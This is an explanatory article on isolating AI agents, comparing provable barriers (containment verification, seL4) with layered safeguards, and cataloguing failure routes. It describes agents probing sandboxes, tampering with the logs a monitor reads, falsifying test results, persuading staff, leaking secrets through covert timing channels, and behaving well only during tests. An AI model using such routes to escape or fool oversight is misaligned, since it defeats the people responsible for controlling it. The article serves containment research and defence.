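# Layered safeguards and isolation guarantees in AI safety

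## What isolation, layered safeguards and residual risk are

In AI safety, isolation means restricting a system so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators allow. Developers use it when testing what a system can do before they know how far to trust it. Many papers call it containment, boxing or confinement.

Some people who work on AI safety think engineers should aim for a barrier they can prove is safe, whatever the system inside it does. Others think any barrier may fail, even one proven safe, so a developer needs several independent safeguards and should err on the side of overestimating the remaining risk.

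The subject grew out of computer security. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) treats the isolation of AI agents (systems that act by running programs and using tools) as a new case of the "confinement problem", whose requirements researchers formalised half a century ago. The usual way to isolate an agent is to run it in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a sandbox that gives the agent a limited view of the file system, bounded access to the network, and no passwords or other credentials unless someone grants them explicitly. Lawyers also use "sandbox" to mean a scheme in which an authority lets firms try out products under its supervision, and *AI Sandboxes* (2026) warns that people often conflate the two meanings.

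### A test run

Suppose a laboratory wants to test a capable agent on hard programming tasks. It puts the agent in a sandbox with no internet access. The tasks require software libraries, so the laboratory connects the sandbox to one internal service where the agent can get them. A separate program, called a monitor, reads the record of the agent's actions and raises an alert when something looks wrong. An operator watches for alerts and can stop the run.

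The software service is an allowed channel, a route through the barrier that the laboratory leaves open because the work needs it. The service also makes "no internet access" a weaker statement than it sounds. The agent has no connection of its own, but the service got its libraries from somewhere, and if it can still reach the internet, a fault in one component could let the agent reach it too. The agent's results are another allowed channel, since somebody has to read them.

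The monitor and the operator are safeguards, or layers. A safeguard is a measure that can prevent, detect or limit harm even when another measure has failed. The monitor and the operator don't contain the agent, but they can limit the harm if the sandbox fails to contain it.

If the laboratory had a proof that the agent could not get out, the proof would assume that the processor, the operating system underneath the sandbox, the program that enforces the sandbox's limits, and the settings an engineer typed in by hand all worked correctly. Together they form the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not check.

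Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for all safeguards. The probability of uncontrolled harm in one run is the product of three probabilities: that the agent gets through the barrier, that the monitor misses it given that it got through, and that the operator fails to stop it in time given both earlier failures. In an invented example where each safeguard is tested on its own, the barrier fails in one run in 100, the monitor misses one staged breach in ten, and the operator is too late for one staged alert in five. Multiplying these rates gives one in 5,000.

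Figures from separate tests can be used for the second and third factors only if the safeguards are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the probability that another fails. Suppose an agent that gets through the barrier can also alter the record that the monitor reads. The monitor then misses every breach, the operator gets no alert, and the risk is one in 100, fifty times higher. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail from one shared cause. A laboratory that did not know whether its safeguards were independent might plan on one in 100 as a conservative estimate, one deliberately set so that, if wrong, it is more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it.

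### Three claims about a barrier

When a laboratory's staff call their sandbox secure, they might mean that it has not failed so far, that it probably won't fail, or that it cannot fail if certain assumptions are true. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

A clean record is the easiest kind of evidence to establish, but it is also the weakest. A barrier that fails on average once in every hundred runs still has about a one in twenty chance of lasting 300 runs without a failure. The record also covers only the agents that the laboratory has already tested, which may have been less capable than the next one or may never have tried to escape.

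To forecast from the record, the laboratory has to assume that future runs will resemble past ones. *Containment Verification* (2026) similarly distinguishes an empirical guarantee, which covers a finite set of tested inputs, from a distributional guarantee, which covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution. A new, stronger model immediately puts the assumption that future runs will resemble past ones in doubt, and a new model is usually the reason for running the test.

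An isolation guarantee is a claim, ideally proved, that no behaviour of the isolated system can produce a forbidden outside effect, provided stated assumptions hold. It covers every sequence of actions the agent could take, including ones nobody has thought of, which is why *Containment Verification* calls this level universal. If the proof is sound, the guarantee holds however clever the agent is, as long as the assumptions are true. The probability of a forbidden effect is therefore no greater than the probability that at least one assumption is false, which somebody has to estimate. In the system that *Containment Verification* describes, the proof covers the software layer between the AI and the outside. It does not cover faults in the operating system, the sandbox or the hardware, or any harm missing from the list of forbidden effects.

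### Why an AI is harder to isolate than ordinary software

Most sandboxed programs, such as web pages or badly written applications, don't try to escape, so the sandbox mainly has to withstand accidents and any attacks a human author prepared beforehand. A capable agent can look for weaknesses while it runs, see what happens, and try something else. It can do this without being malicious, because an agent whose route to completing a hard task is blocked may treat the block as another obstacle to overcome.

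Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) started from this difference in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. They searched a public database of security flaws for common sandboxing and virtualisation products, and found that every major product they checked had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years. They wrote that engineers could probably find and fix the flaws that are easy enough for a human to find, but saw no reason to think that any of the products would withstand an intelligence greater than ours. Their count is old, but the pattern has continued. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, lists documented flaws in sandboxes for AI systems, including missing separation between the files of different sessions. Breaches of AI test environments in 2026 have since made this a practical concern.

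Babcock and his co-authors found that physically disconnecting the machine from every network is insufficient even in a laboratory, where it is feasible. A disconnected system could still falsify the results of its own test, interfere with the monitor, or change the hardware it runs on so that something persists after the run.

The other difference is that an AI has to communicate to be useful. A laboratory that seals a system completely learns nothing from testing it and gets no work out of it. Every answer that a person reads is a channel, as is every program the agent writes that someone later runs elsewhere. Babcock and colleagues worried especially about persuasion, since an AI with strong social skills might talk a staff member into a seemingly harmless action that lets it out. But they noted that only a few people need to deal with the system directly, so a laboratory can choose and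 train them carefully. They also hoped that researchers could keep the system from seeing information that could help it escape, such as security manuals and books on psychology. That is less realistic now, because developers train large models on enormous quantities of public text that includes much of this material.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

Because stronger isolation costs more, the same 2017 guidelines sort containment measures into three levels, largely by what researchers would put up with.

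Light containment, such as a network firewall, is cheap and convenient enough for a team that does not expect its system to be dangerous. Medium containment raises costs modestly, within the same order of magnitude, and suits researchers who know their system may have about human ability. One example is redundant outside supervision in real time, tested with varied drills. Heavy containment requires strong theoretical reason to believe that nothing inside, even a superintelligence, can get around it. The guidelines' example is to limit the system's output to a few yes-or-no answers, shuffled before anyone sees them, so that the system cannot compose a persuasive message.

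The example laboratory's containment is between light and medium. Its sandbox is light containment. Its monitor and operator look like medium containment, but there is only one of each, and they would need drills to qualify as medium.

Heavy containment is the closest of the three to an isolation guarantee, but Babcock and colleagues doubted that anyone in a competitive field would adopt it, since it would make them fall behind. Current practice seems to support this doubt. The isolation methods that *Ring-0 by Default* lists for today's agents are mostly containers and small virtual machines, which the 2017 scheme would class as light. An agent that has to fetch libraries and write programs could hardly do its job if limited to a handful of shuffled yes-or-no answers. The guidelines also recommend combining dissimilar mechanisms, so that a flaw in one does not compromise the whole, and adding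 tripwires, which are monitors that shut the system down when they detect an anomaly. They describe containment as a tool for testing AI systems while researchers work on making the systems themselves safe, not as a long-term solution.

### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means arranging several safeguards so that no single failure leads to harm. The phrase is military. In NRC's *Defense in Depth*, an article for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the historian Thomas Wellock traces it to the First World War, when the French and German armies replaced the single front line with deep systems of trenches and strong points. In *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) date the strategy itself much earlier. Its purpose is to delay an attacker with several lines, where a single strong line might break.

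Nuclear engineers borrowed the idea during the Second World War. The people responsible for the first plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, feared an explosive release of radiation and set up "lines of defense". These included sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and a second backup shutdown system that would have destroyed the reactor to save its operators. Wellock finds the phrase "defense in depth" in use at Hanford in 1958, and in 1965 Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

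Drouin and colleagues explain the reasoning with the example of a ship, which is less likely to be left adrift with four reasonably reliable engines than with one, however much effort goes into perfecting the one. Engines of different types are better still. The researchers' review shows that sixty years of official documents never settled on a single definition of defence in depth. The commission's glossary calls for independent and redundant layers, so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a task force explained that several layers are needed because unforeseen interactions and undetected shared faults limit how well any level of prevention can work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) arranges the safeguards in five levels and lists their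 independence as a key element.

Nuclear engineers borrowed the idea of layered defenses from the military. Military trenches were designed for an enemy who would look for the weak point, whereas reactor safety deals mainly with broken equipment and human error. An AI agent that searches for a way out is closer to the military case.

### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered safeguards comes from the psychologist James Reason (2000), who compared each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese in *Human error*. Every slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. Harm follows only when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Some holes come from active failures, which are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which are decisions by designers and managers that may lie dormant for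 years. In the laboratory, an operator who dismisses an alert commits an active failure, and an overly broad permission set on the software service last spring is a latent condition.

The picture comes directly from the nuclear idea. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, recount how John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub in 1987, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety investigator, later added the comparison to cheese.

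The Swiss cheese model's simplicity makes it easy to misunderstand. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 health-care professionals who said they knew the model well. About nine in ten agreed that plugging a hole makes a system safer, but fewer than a third chose adding a slice, which is the central idea of defence in depth. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, objected that the model assumes independent barriers and leaves it partly to chance whether the holes align. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, argues that the critics got the model wrong. Larouzee and Le Coze point to a 1993 version in which management decisions weaken the barriers directly, which allows for a shared cause, though the famous drawing that most people remember does not show one. Reason himself replied that he had never meant it as a scientific model that an experiment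 could refute.

For AI, the more serious limit of the Swiss cheese model is one Perneger mentions in passing, which is that it draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". Holes rarely line up by accident, but an agent can search for ones that do, and if the holes move, it can try again later. Searching takes attempts, though, and a monitor can detect an attempt that fails at one layer. The value of the extra layers therefore depends a good deal on whether the agent can probe them undetected.

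### Where the views part

The laboratory's engineers could agree on all of these terms and still disagree about what to do before the next run. They could disagree about whether the assumptions behind an isolation guarantee hold for their own machines, and how to check. They could also disagree about whether the monitor would still have its usual chance of catching a breach when the barrier fails, or whether the same cause would already have disabled it. With a fixed number of engineers and weeks, they would have to choose between working on one barrier that they can prove things about and working on several weaker safeguards that differ from one another. And when they estimate the residual risk with very little evidence, they would have to decide whether to aim for the most accurate figure or deliberately overestimate, and by how much.

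## The case for a guaranteed barrier

Engineers who want a single barrier with provable guarantees worry mainly about an agent that keeps trying to escape. Suppose a safeguard stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts. If every attempt has the same chance of success and nobody intervenes, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This probability passes 50% at about 700 attempts and 99% at about 4,600. A human intruder might give up long before then, but an agent that works at machine speed, or in many copies at once, might make that many attempts quickly.

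The one-in-1,000 figure may not hold either, since a more capable agent may choose better attempts. *Containment Verification*, by Royce Moon and Lav Varshney, argues that every method that works on the AI itself has this problem. Researchers have built models with hidden bad behaviour that survived standard safety training, and have found that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. Protocols designed for untrusted AI have lowered the success rate of attacks, but not to zero. Each of these methods relies on something about the AI's learned behaviour that nobody can prove and that becomes harder to check as the AI improves.

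A proof that covers every possible action addresses both worries. The risk is then at most the probability that some assumption is false, no matter how many attempts the agent makes or how capable it is. This holds only if the agent cannot make an assumption false by its own actions, so the choice of assumptions matters as much as the proof. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the most general form of the argument, which is that a system cannot do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes.

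Engineers in other fields already build devices on this principle. When a nuclear reactor loses active control, its control rods drop under gravity and stop the reaction. A pressure relief valve opens at a set pressure, whatever caused the pressure to rise. A processor's memory protection keeps one program out of another's memory, whatever the first program attempts. The designers did not have to predict how the controlled system would go wrong. A rod can still jam, but it needs only a few conditions to drop, and an inspector can check them. The comparison is imperfect because an AI system might look for ways to defeat its barrier, which a reactor cannot do.

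### How containment verification works

A language model only produces text. Ordinary software has to read that text and carry out any action, such as opening a file or calling a tool. Programmers call this software an agentic framework. Moon and Varshney's proofs are about the framework, not the model.

The framework accepts only actions of a fixed type, which specifies the kinds of action allowed and the values each can contain. The proof allows the AI to submit any sequence of valid actions, however long. It therefore applies equally to a brilliant, hostile agent and a random number generator, and doesn't depend on the AI's training or intentions.

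The engineer then writes an abstract model of what the framework should do and an operational model of what the program does. In each step of either model, an action *a* in state *s* produces an event *e* at the boundary and leads to a new state *s′*. The event is an outside effect, or an explicit "no effect" if the framework refuses the action. A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) determines whether the step is permitted.

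The soundness theorem rests on two assumptions:

1. **The abstract model is safe.** Every step it can take satisfies the policy, whatever sequence of actions arrives.
2. **The program refines the abstract model.** The two start in matching states. Whenever their states match and the program takes a step on some action, the abstract model can take a step on the same action that produces a matching event and ends in a matching state. If the policy permits the abstract step, it also permits the program's step.

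These imply that every step the program takes satisfies the policy, whatever strategy the AI uses. The proof goes through a run one step at a time. Because the starting states match, the program's first step has a counterpart in the abstract model. That counterpart satisfies the policy, so the program's step does too. The states still match afterwards, so the same reasoning applies to every later step.

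Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, which checks both assumptions for a given framework. But the theorem is about events in a model. To apply it to a real machine, the laboratory also needs effect exclusivity, which means that every outside effect available to the agent must pass through the verified interface and appear in the model as an event. Dafny cannot check this condition because it depends on what else is on the machine and how the machine is set up.

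The trusted base therefore includes effect exclusivity, the policy, the rules for matching the two models, Dafny and its compiler, and a small piece of code that turns the AI's output into typed actions. It does not include the AI. A deployed system could still fail if an effect bypasses the interface or the policy omits something its author meant to forbid. Dafny would detect neither mistake, although it would reject a faulty refinement proof.

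### Three permitted actions and a fourth

Suppose the laboratory gives its agent an interface with three actions: read a file, fetch a software library, and submit an answer. The policy permits reading only inside the task folder, fetching only from an approved list, and submitting only to one results file.

Suppose the agent asks to read a file of passwords in another folder. The request is a correctly filled form, so the proof has to cover it. In the abstract model, the response to such a request is "no effect". The refinement proof shows that the program's response must match, so the program does not open the file. The engineer does not have to test every file name an agent could ask for, because the proof covers the check that the program applies to all of them. Moon and Varshney also write, "An agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it." For example, the agent cannot send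 an e-mail, because there is no form for sending one.

Programmers do much of their work by typing commands, so an engineer might add a fourth action, "run this command", with a blank that accepts any text. If the policy's new rule for commands permits any text, Dafny will still accept the proof, and the laboratory can still truthfully claim that every event satisfies the policy. But a command could read the password file or send data anywhere the machine can reach, so the policy would permit nearly everything the other three rules were meant to prevent.

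Suppose instead that the rule permits only commands on a list. The model can record that a listed command ran, but the command's effects on files and networks depend on other programs that the model does not describe. Those effects reach the outside without passing through the interface as modelled events, so effect exclusivity fails. To restore it, the engineer would have to model what each listed command can do, which amounts to replacing the command line with narrower actions.

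Moon and Varshney accept this consequence. They write that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow an interface the framework's author exposes, and that exposing a general command line eliminates the guarantee. They also consider the visibility of this choice an advantage, because anyone can read the list of permitted actions and object to it, whereas nobody can tell from a model's training what it will do.

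### What Moon and Varshney verified

The researchers tested the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines with the same basic loop as larger ones. Its interface has four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. Dafny translated the verified code into Python, the framework's language. When the researchers gave the running version a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

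Such proofs usually take people a long time to write, so Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs and used Dafny to check them. In four runs on two small agent programs, Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. A reader does not have to trust the language model that wrote a proof, because Dafny rejects a wrong one.

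In one of the two programs, the specification missed the important action, which was reading documents. The standard policy template did not mention that action, and a language model that could see the program's code left the template's list of tool calls permanently empty. The rule "every tool call is on the approved list" was therefore true only because there were no tool calls to check, and the document reading went unmonitored. The specification still passed all three checks that the researchers had built to catch bad specifications. They reported the gap and proposed a further check to close it. The experiment supports the claim that machines can now write the proofs with little effort, at least for very small programs. The researchers had not yet tried the method on a framework with dozens of kinds of action.

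Moon and Varshney rely on ordinary sandboxes to handle faults beneath the framework and leaks through the timing of operations. Engineers test and audit these sandboxes but do not prove them correct. In April 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system that for nearly a decade had let ordinary users take full control of a machine. Moon and Varshney cite it as an example of what auditing can miss. They also leave the content of the agent's answers to other methods. The proof would still hold if the agent submitted a false or manipulative answer to the results file.

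### Proving isolation for an operating system

A laboratory that needs a command line can apply the proof at a lower level, to the barrier around the whole computing environment in which the commands run. The best evidence that this is possible comes from seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication for every other program. If a microkernel works correctly, it can divide one computer into compartments that affect each other only through authorised connections.

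The seL4 proofs use refinement too. An abstract specification describes what the kernel should do, and the proof shows that the C code behaves only in ways the specification allows, for every starting state and every sequence of inputs. The researchers completed this proof in 2009 and then proved security properties of the specification. Those properties also hold for the code, because they hold for every behaviour the specification allows and the code has no other behaviours. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues estimate in *seL4* that this approach cut the effort of their security proof by about a factor of ten.

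The seL4 project groups these security properties under three names. Integrity means a program cannot change data without authorisation, availability means it cannot interfere with another program's access to resources, and confidentiality means it cannot learn another program's information without authorisation. Klein, Andronick and colleagues also describe a proof that the machine code correctly implements the C code, so the compiler does not have to be trusted.

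The confidentiality proof is close to what a laboratory would want for a capable agent. Murray and colleagues assumed that all programs outside the kernel are malicious and cooperate with each other, and that the attacker knows the system's code and configuration and can run any sequence of instructions. The proof shows that information still flows only where the configuration allows, within stated limits. It covers 8,830 lines of C code and applies once a trusted program has set up the compartments and removed itself. It does not cover leaks through fine differences in timing, and it requires that devices cannot write directly to memory.

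The researchers had to change the kernel to make this true. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security*, the original scheduler, which decides what runs next, leaked information through its decisions. The version in the proof gives each compartment a fixed slice of time. Through the proof, the researchers also found several ordinary kernel features that could carry information between compartments, some not immediately obvious, and they ruled out using these features across a boundary.

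*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a practical test of seL4 by the US defence research agency DARPA. Professional attackers first spent six weeks on several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. Researchers then rebuilt the software of the two aircraft around seL4, with the code for communicating with the ground in one compartment and an unverified Linux system running a camera application in another. The attackers received full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, all the source code, and another six weeks. They could destroy the camera application, even in flight, but they could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight controls.

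The proof covers every instruction that the human attackers could have run. Their six weeks of failed attacks would be weak evidence about a future AI on their own, but they add evidence about the proof's assumptions, such as whether the engineers had configured the compartments correctly. The test did not cover all of these assumptions, since physical attacks were out of bounds and the programme assumed that the hardware worked.

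The longer record also favours the proofs. The seL4 project reports no functional defects in verified code since 2009. Over the same period, its developers found defects in configurations the proofs do not cover, including the multicore one. They also found small faults in every kind of unverified code within the verified configurations, such as the startup code. This is the project's own account, but an outside test of another verified program gave a similar result. As Fisher and colleagues recount, in 2011 the programming-language researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers, found using automatically generated test programs. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, and all of those were in its unverified front end or its model of the hardware.

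In both projects, the faults were outside what the proof covered. People who favour guarantees see this as a reason to value an explicit list of assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* argues that such a list lets people who want to trust the system examine a few small, specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. These pieces include the hardware, about 340 lines of low-level code on one type of processor, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code.

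An engineer could use the same arrangement for the laboratory's agent. The agent would have a full command line inside one compartment, just as the attackers had administrator rights inside theirs. A small verified program in a neighbouring compartment would hold the only connection to the outside and accept only the three permitted actions. The agent could run any command, but its commands would affect the outside only through that program. Verification takes considerable work. Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 took two person-years to design and write, eleven more to prove correct, and another nine to develop tools for the proof. The proof is about 480,000 lines long, for a kernel of about 10,000 lines.

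### Guaranteed safe AI

A barrier proof limits what leaves a computer, but some researchers want guarantees about what an AI does to the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes building such guarantees from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces checkable evidence that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. Containment verification has the same structure on a very small scale, with the interface and its events as the world model, the policy as the specification, and Dafny as the verifier.

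The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and should overestimate the possible effects where feasible. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The guarantee can be a proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. If neither is available, an estimate of that limit would be acceptable, provided it becomes more accurate with more computation.

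Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot support high confidence that an AI system is safe, since testers may miss a serious failure. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. A system that could recognise a test might also behave well only during tests. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports having a theory of why a structure stands up, but it is weaker support for machine-checked proof, since civil engineers also rely on generous safety margins.

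Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call provable safety the only path that guarantees controlled artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities at or above human level). They would require an AI to supply a proof of safety with each action it recommends. Nobody would have to understand how the AI works, because a simple program can check a proof even if finding it took great intelligence. If "guarantee" means proof, calling this the only path is close to true by definition. Their claim that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to prove things about them is more doubtful. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally, although theoretical proposals exist. A barrier around a computer avoids most of this difficulty, because "does not open files outside this folder" is much easier to define than "does not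 harm anyone".

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

In these sources, the largest test of the wider idea is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led it from its start in 2024. The plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees in areas such as energy grids. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs against a specification before anyone acts on them.

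In late 2025 the programme cancelled its plan to spend £18 million on a team to develop the machine-learning side of the gatekeeper, and moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. ARIA (2025) said in an interview that it now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway, which made such a team much less valuable. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the related reason that the original plan had assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong.

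Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. Its first practical target is cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

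The oldest practical objection to guarantees is that proving them takes too much work. Faster progress in AI has made it more plausible that proofs will become easy. Ammann notes that the effort of proof has scaled poorly with the size of the system, and expects AI tools to change this. But the same progress has made developers less likely to agree to release powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper. A proved barrier is a narrower goal that does not need international agreement, since one laboratory can build it for its own tests.

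The revised plan still depends partly on the AI that writes the proofs. Ammann lists as open questions how much AI can help if nobody trusts it blindly, and whether advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. She also expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them, which they will still have to understand and check themselves.

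## What an isolation guarantee depends on

An isolation guarantee holds only while its assumptions are true. For a barrier like the one around the laboratory's agent, there are six of them:

1. The specification forbids the right things.
2. The model matches the running program.
3. The hardware behaves as its manual describes.
4. There is no channel that the model leaves out.
5. The allowed channels carry only the intended effects.
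6. People and later changes preserve the configuration that the proof assumes.

Researchers have documented failures of each, though some of these come from experiments and not from systems in use.

### The specification and the model

One of the specifications that language models wrote for *Containment Verification* passed every check even though it omitted the agent's most important action, reading documents. A careful reader could have found that gap. Some rules pose a harder problem because nobody can write them in the form a barrier needs.

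Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a filter can enforce if it monitors a program's steps and stops the program just before a violation. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. The violation has to be detectable from the steps so far. The filter can enforce "never open a file outside the task folder", because the forbidden step is visible when the program attempts it, but it can't enforce "never reveal the password". If an agent reads a password and then submits the answer 4,812, whether that number reveals anything depends on what the agent would have submitted if the password had been different, and the filter monitors only one run.

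The laboratory could instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of letting no message out after the program has read a file. This prevents the leak, but it also blocks every harmless message after that point. The seL4 confidentiality proof avoids this difficulty because it compares all possible runs of the kernel in advance, which a filter cannot do.

Even with the right specification, the proof is about a model that is simpler than the program. The theorem in *Containment Verification* covers an operational model of the framework, not the Python program that runs, and the model leaves out timing and simultaneous actions. If the real framework handled two actions at once, its check on one could be out of date by the time it carried out that action. The proof would not reveal this fault because the model takes one action at a time. The few bugs that testing found in CompCert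 were also outside what its proof covered.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Memory protection, one of the fail-safes that inspired *Containment Verification*, depends on the processor. In January 2018, researchers disclosed that memory protection on many processors did not keep programs out of each other's memory.

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and carrying them out early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results. The discarded work still affected how quickly the processor did certain things afterwards, and a program could use those differences to infer data it had no permission to read. Designers had assumed that discarded work could reveal nothing. The Meltdown flaw exposed the operating system's memory to ordinary programs, mainly on Intel processors. Spectre, a related family of flaws, affected almost all modern processors.

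A proof about software could not have caught Meltdown or Spectre. If engineers had proved that an operating system divided memory correctly, their proof would have stayed valid even on an affected machine, where memory was not private. The flaws had been in products for more than a decade before several teams found them at about the same time. Operating-system developers soon blocked Meltdown with changes that slowed computers somewhat, but researchers kept finding new variants of Spectre for years.

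The laboratory could run its agent on a separate computer that holds no secrets. A hardware flaw would then expose less, though the hardware assumption could still be false.

### Channels that nobody intended

Long before Spectre, computer scientists knew that a program could leak information through timing. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. He wanted a method that would work for any program, however it misbehaved, and a laboratory wants the same for its agent.

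Lampson sorted the escape routes into three groups. Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can later read, such as files. Legitimate channels are outputs the program has to produce, such as a bill for its services. Covert channels are side effects that nobody intended to carry information. For example, a program could vary its load on the computer, and another program could detect the resulting changes in its own speed. The signal would be noisy, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding makes it reliable for even the smallest nonzero effect.

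His simplest rule, total isolation, forbids the confined program to call any other program. He rejected it as "quite impractical", since even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. Under his alternative, the operators must confine each program it calls or trust that program not to leak. In the example laboratory, the agent calls the software service, so the laboratory must confine the service too or add it to the trusted base.

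A trusted program has to block every channel, so someone has to list them all. Lampson thought the list would be surprisingly long but finite, and he doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in even a moderately complex system. The absence of unmodelled channels is therefore perhaps the hardest assumption to check. A proof can help, as it did with seL4, but it can expose only channels the model can represent, and seL4's model leaves out fine timing.

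Closing covert channels also slows the computer down. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to slow the system unreasonably. Lampson's less demanding option was to limit how much information a covert channel can carry. Whether this is enough depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a 128-bit encryption key would leak in about two minutes, while a terabyte of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) would take about 250,000 years.

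A covert channel also needs a receiver. An agent that signals by slowing the machine communicates nothing unless another program or a person is looking for the signal. A lone agent may have no receiver, but if many agents share hardware, one could receive another's signals.

Ordinary software bugs can open unmodelled channels with no receiver. When Babcock and colleagues searched for flaws in sandboxing products in 2017, they could count only those that people had already found. Copy Fail, a Linux flaw disclosed in April 2026, probably entered Linux at about the time of that search, which suggests that such counts understate the problem. Babcock and colleagues hoped that a good design would eventually earn confidence after many independent experts had reviewed it. Linux is among the most closely examined programs in the world, yet Copy Fail went undetected through years of review.

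### Channels left open on purpose

An agent can also do harm through a channel that the laboratory left open. Lampson's example is the bill for using a program, which the program's owner has to see. The program could set the amount to encode a message. Restricting the bill's format limits the message to a few bits or tens of bits. To close the channel completely, the customer would have to determine the bill, so that the program could not affect it.

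The laboratory could restrict its results file in the same way, for example by accepting only multiple-choice answers. But it has to leave the agent some freedom to choose those answers, because the purpose of the test is to learn something about the agent that the laboratory does not already know.

A person who reads the agent's output can act on it, which makes the channel more powerful. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) cite an informal experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played a confined AI in a text conversation and persuaded some volunteers to let him out. He did not publish the transcripts, and the "AI" was human, so the experiment is poor evidence of how often persuasion would work, but it shows that limiting a system to conversation does not guarantee containment.

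### People and later changes

A proof covers a particular configuration, which people may later change. For example, an engineer who enabled more processor cores to speed up a test would be relying on a version of seL4 that the proofs do not cover, and might not notice any difference.

Such changes may be deliberate. Babcock and colleagues worried that researchers might disable something critical to security to get work done if a containment system did not work with their usual tools or was too tedious to configure. Misconfigured test environments also contributed to breaches at AI developers in 2026. A laboratory could reduce this risk by having software compare the running configuration with the one in the proof before each test, but then it would also have to trust that software.

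### The computability argument

Alfonseca and colleagues raise the more basic objection that total containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds, is mathematically impossible.

The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. If a checking program could, someone could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about this second program.

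Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose that a procedure Harm(*R*, *D*) could determine, for every program *R* and input *D*, whether running *R* on *D* would harm humans.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* without affecting the outside world and then does something harmful.
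3. HaltHarm causes harm if and only if *T* stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether *T* stops on *I*. No procedure can do this for every *T* and *I*, so Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to AI, the researchers assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and that its language includes at least one operation that harms humans. They define a machine as containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need Harm, so they conclude it cannot exist.

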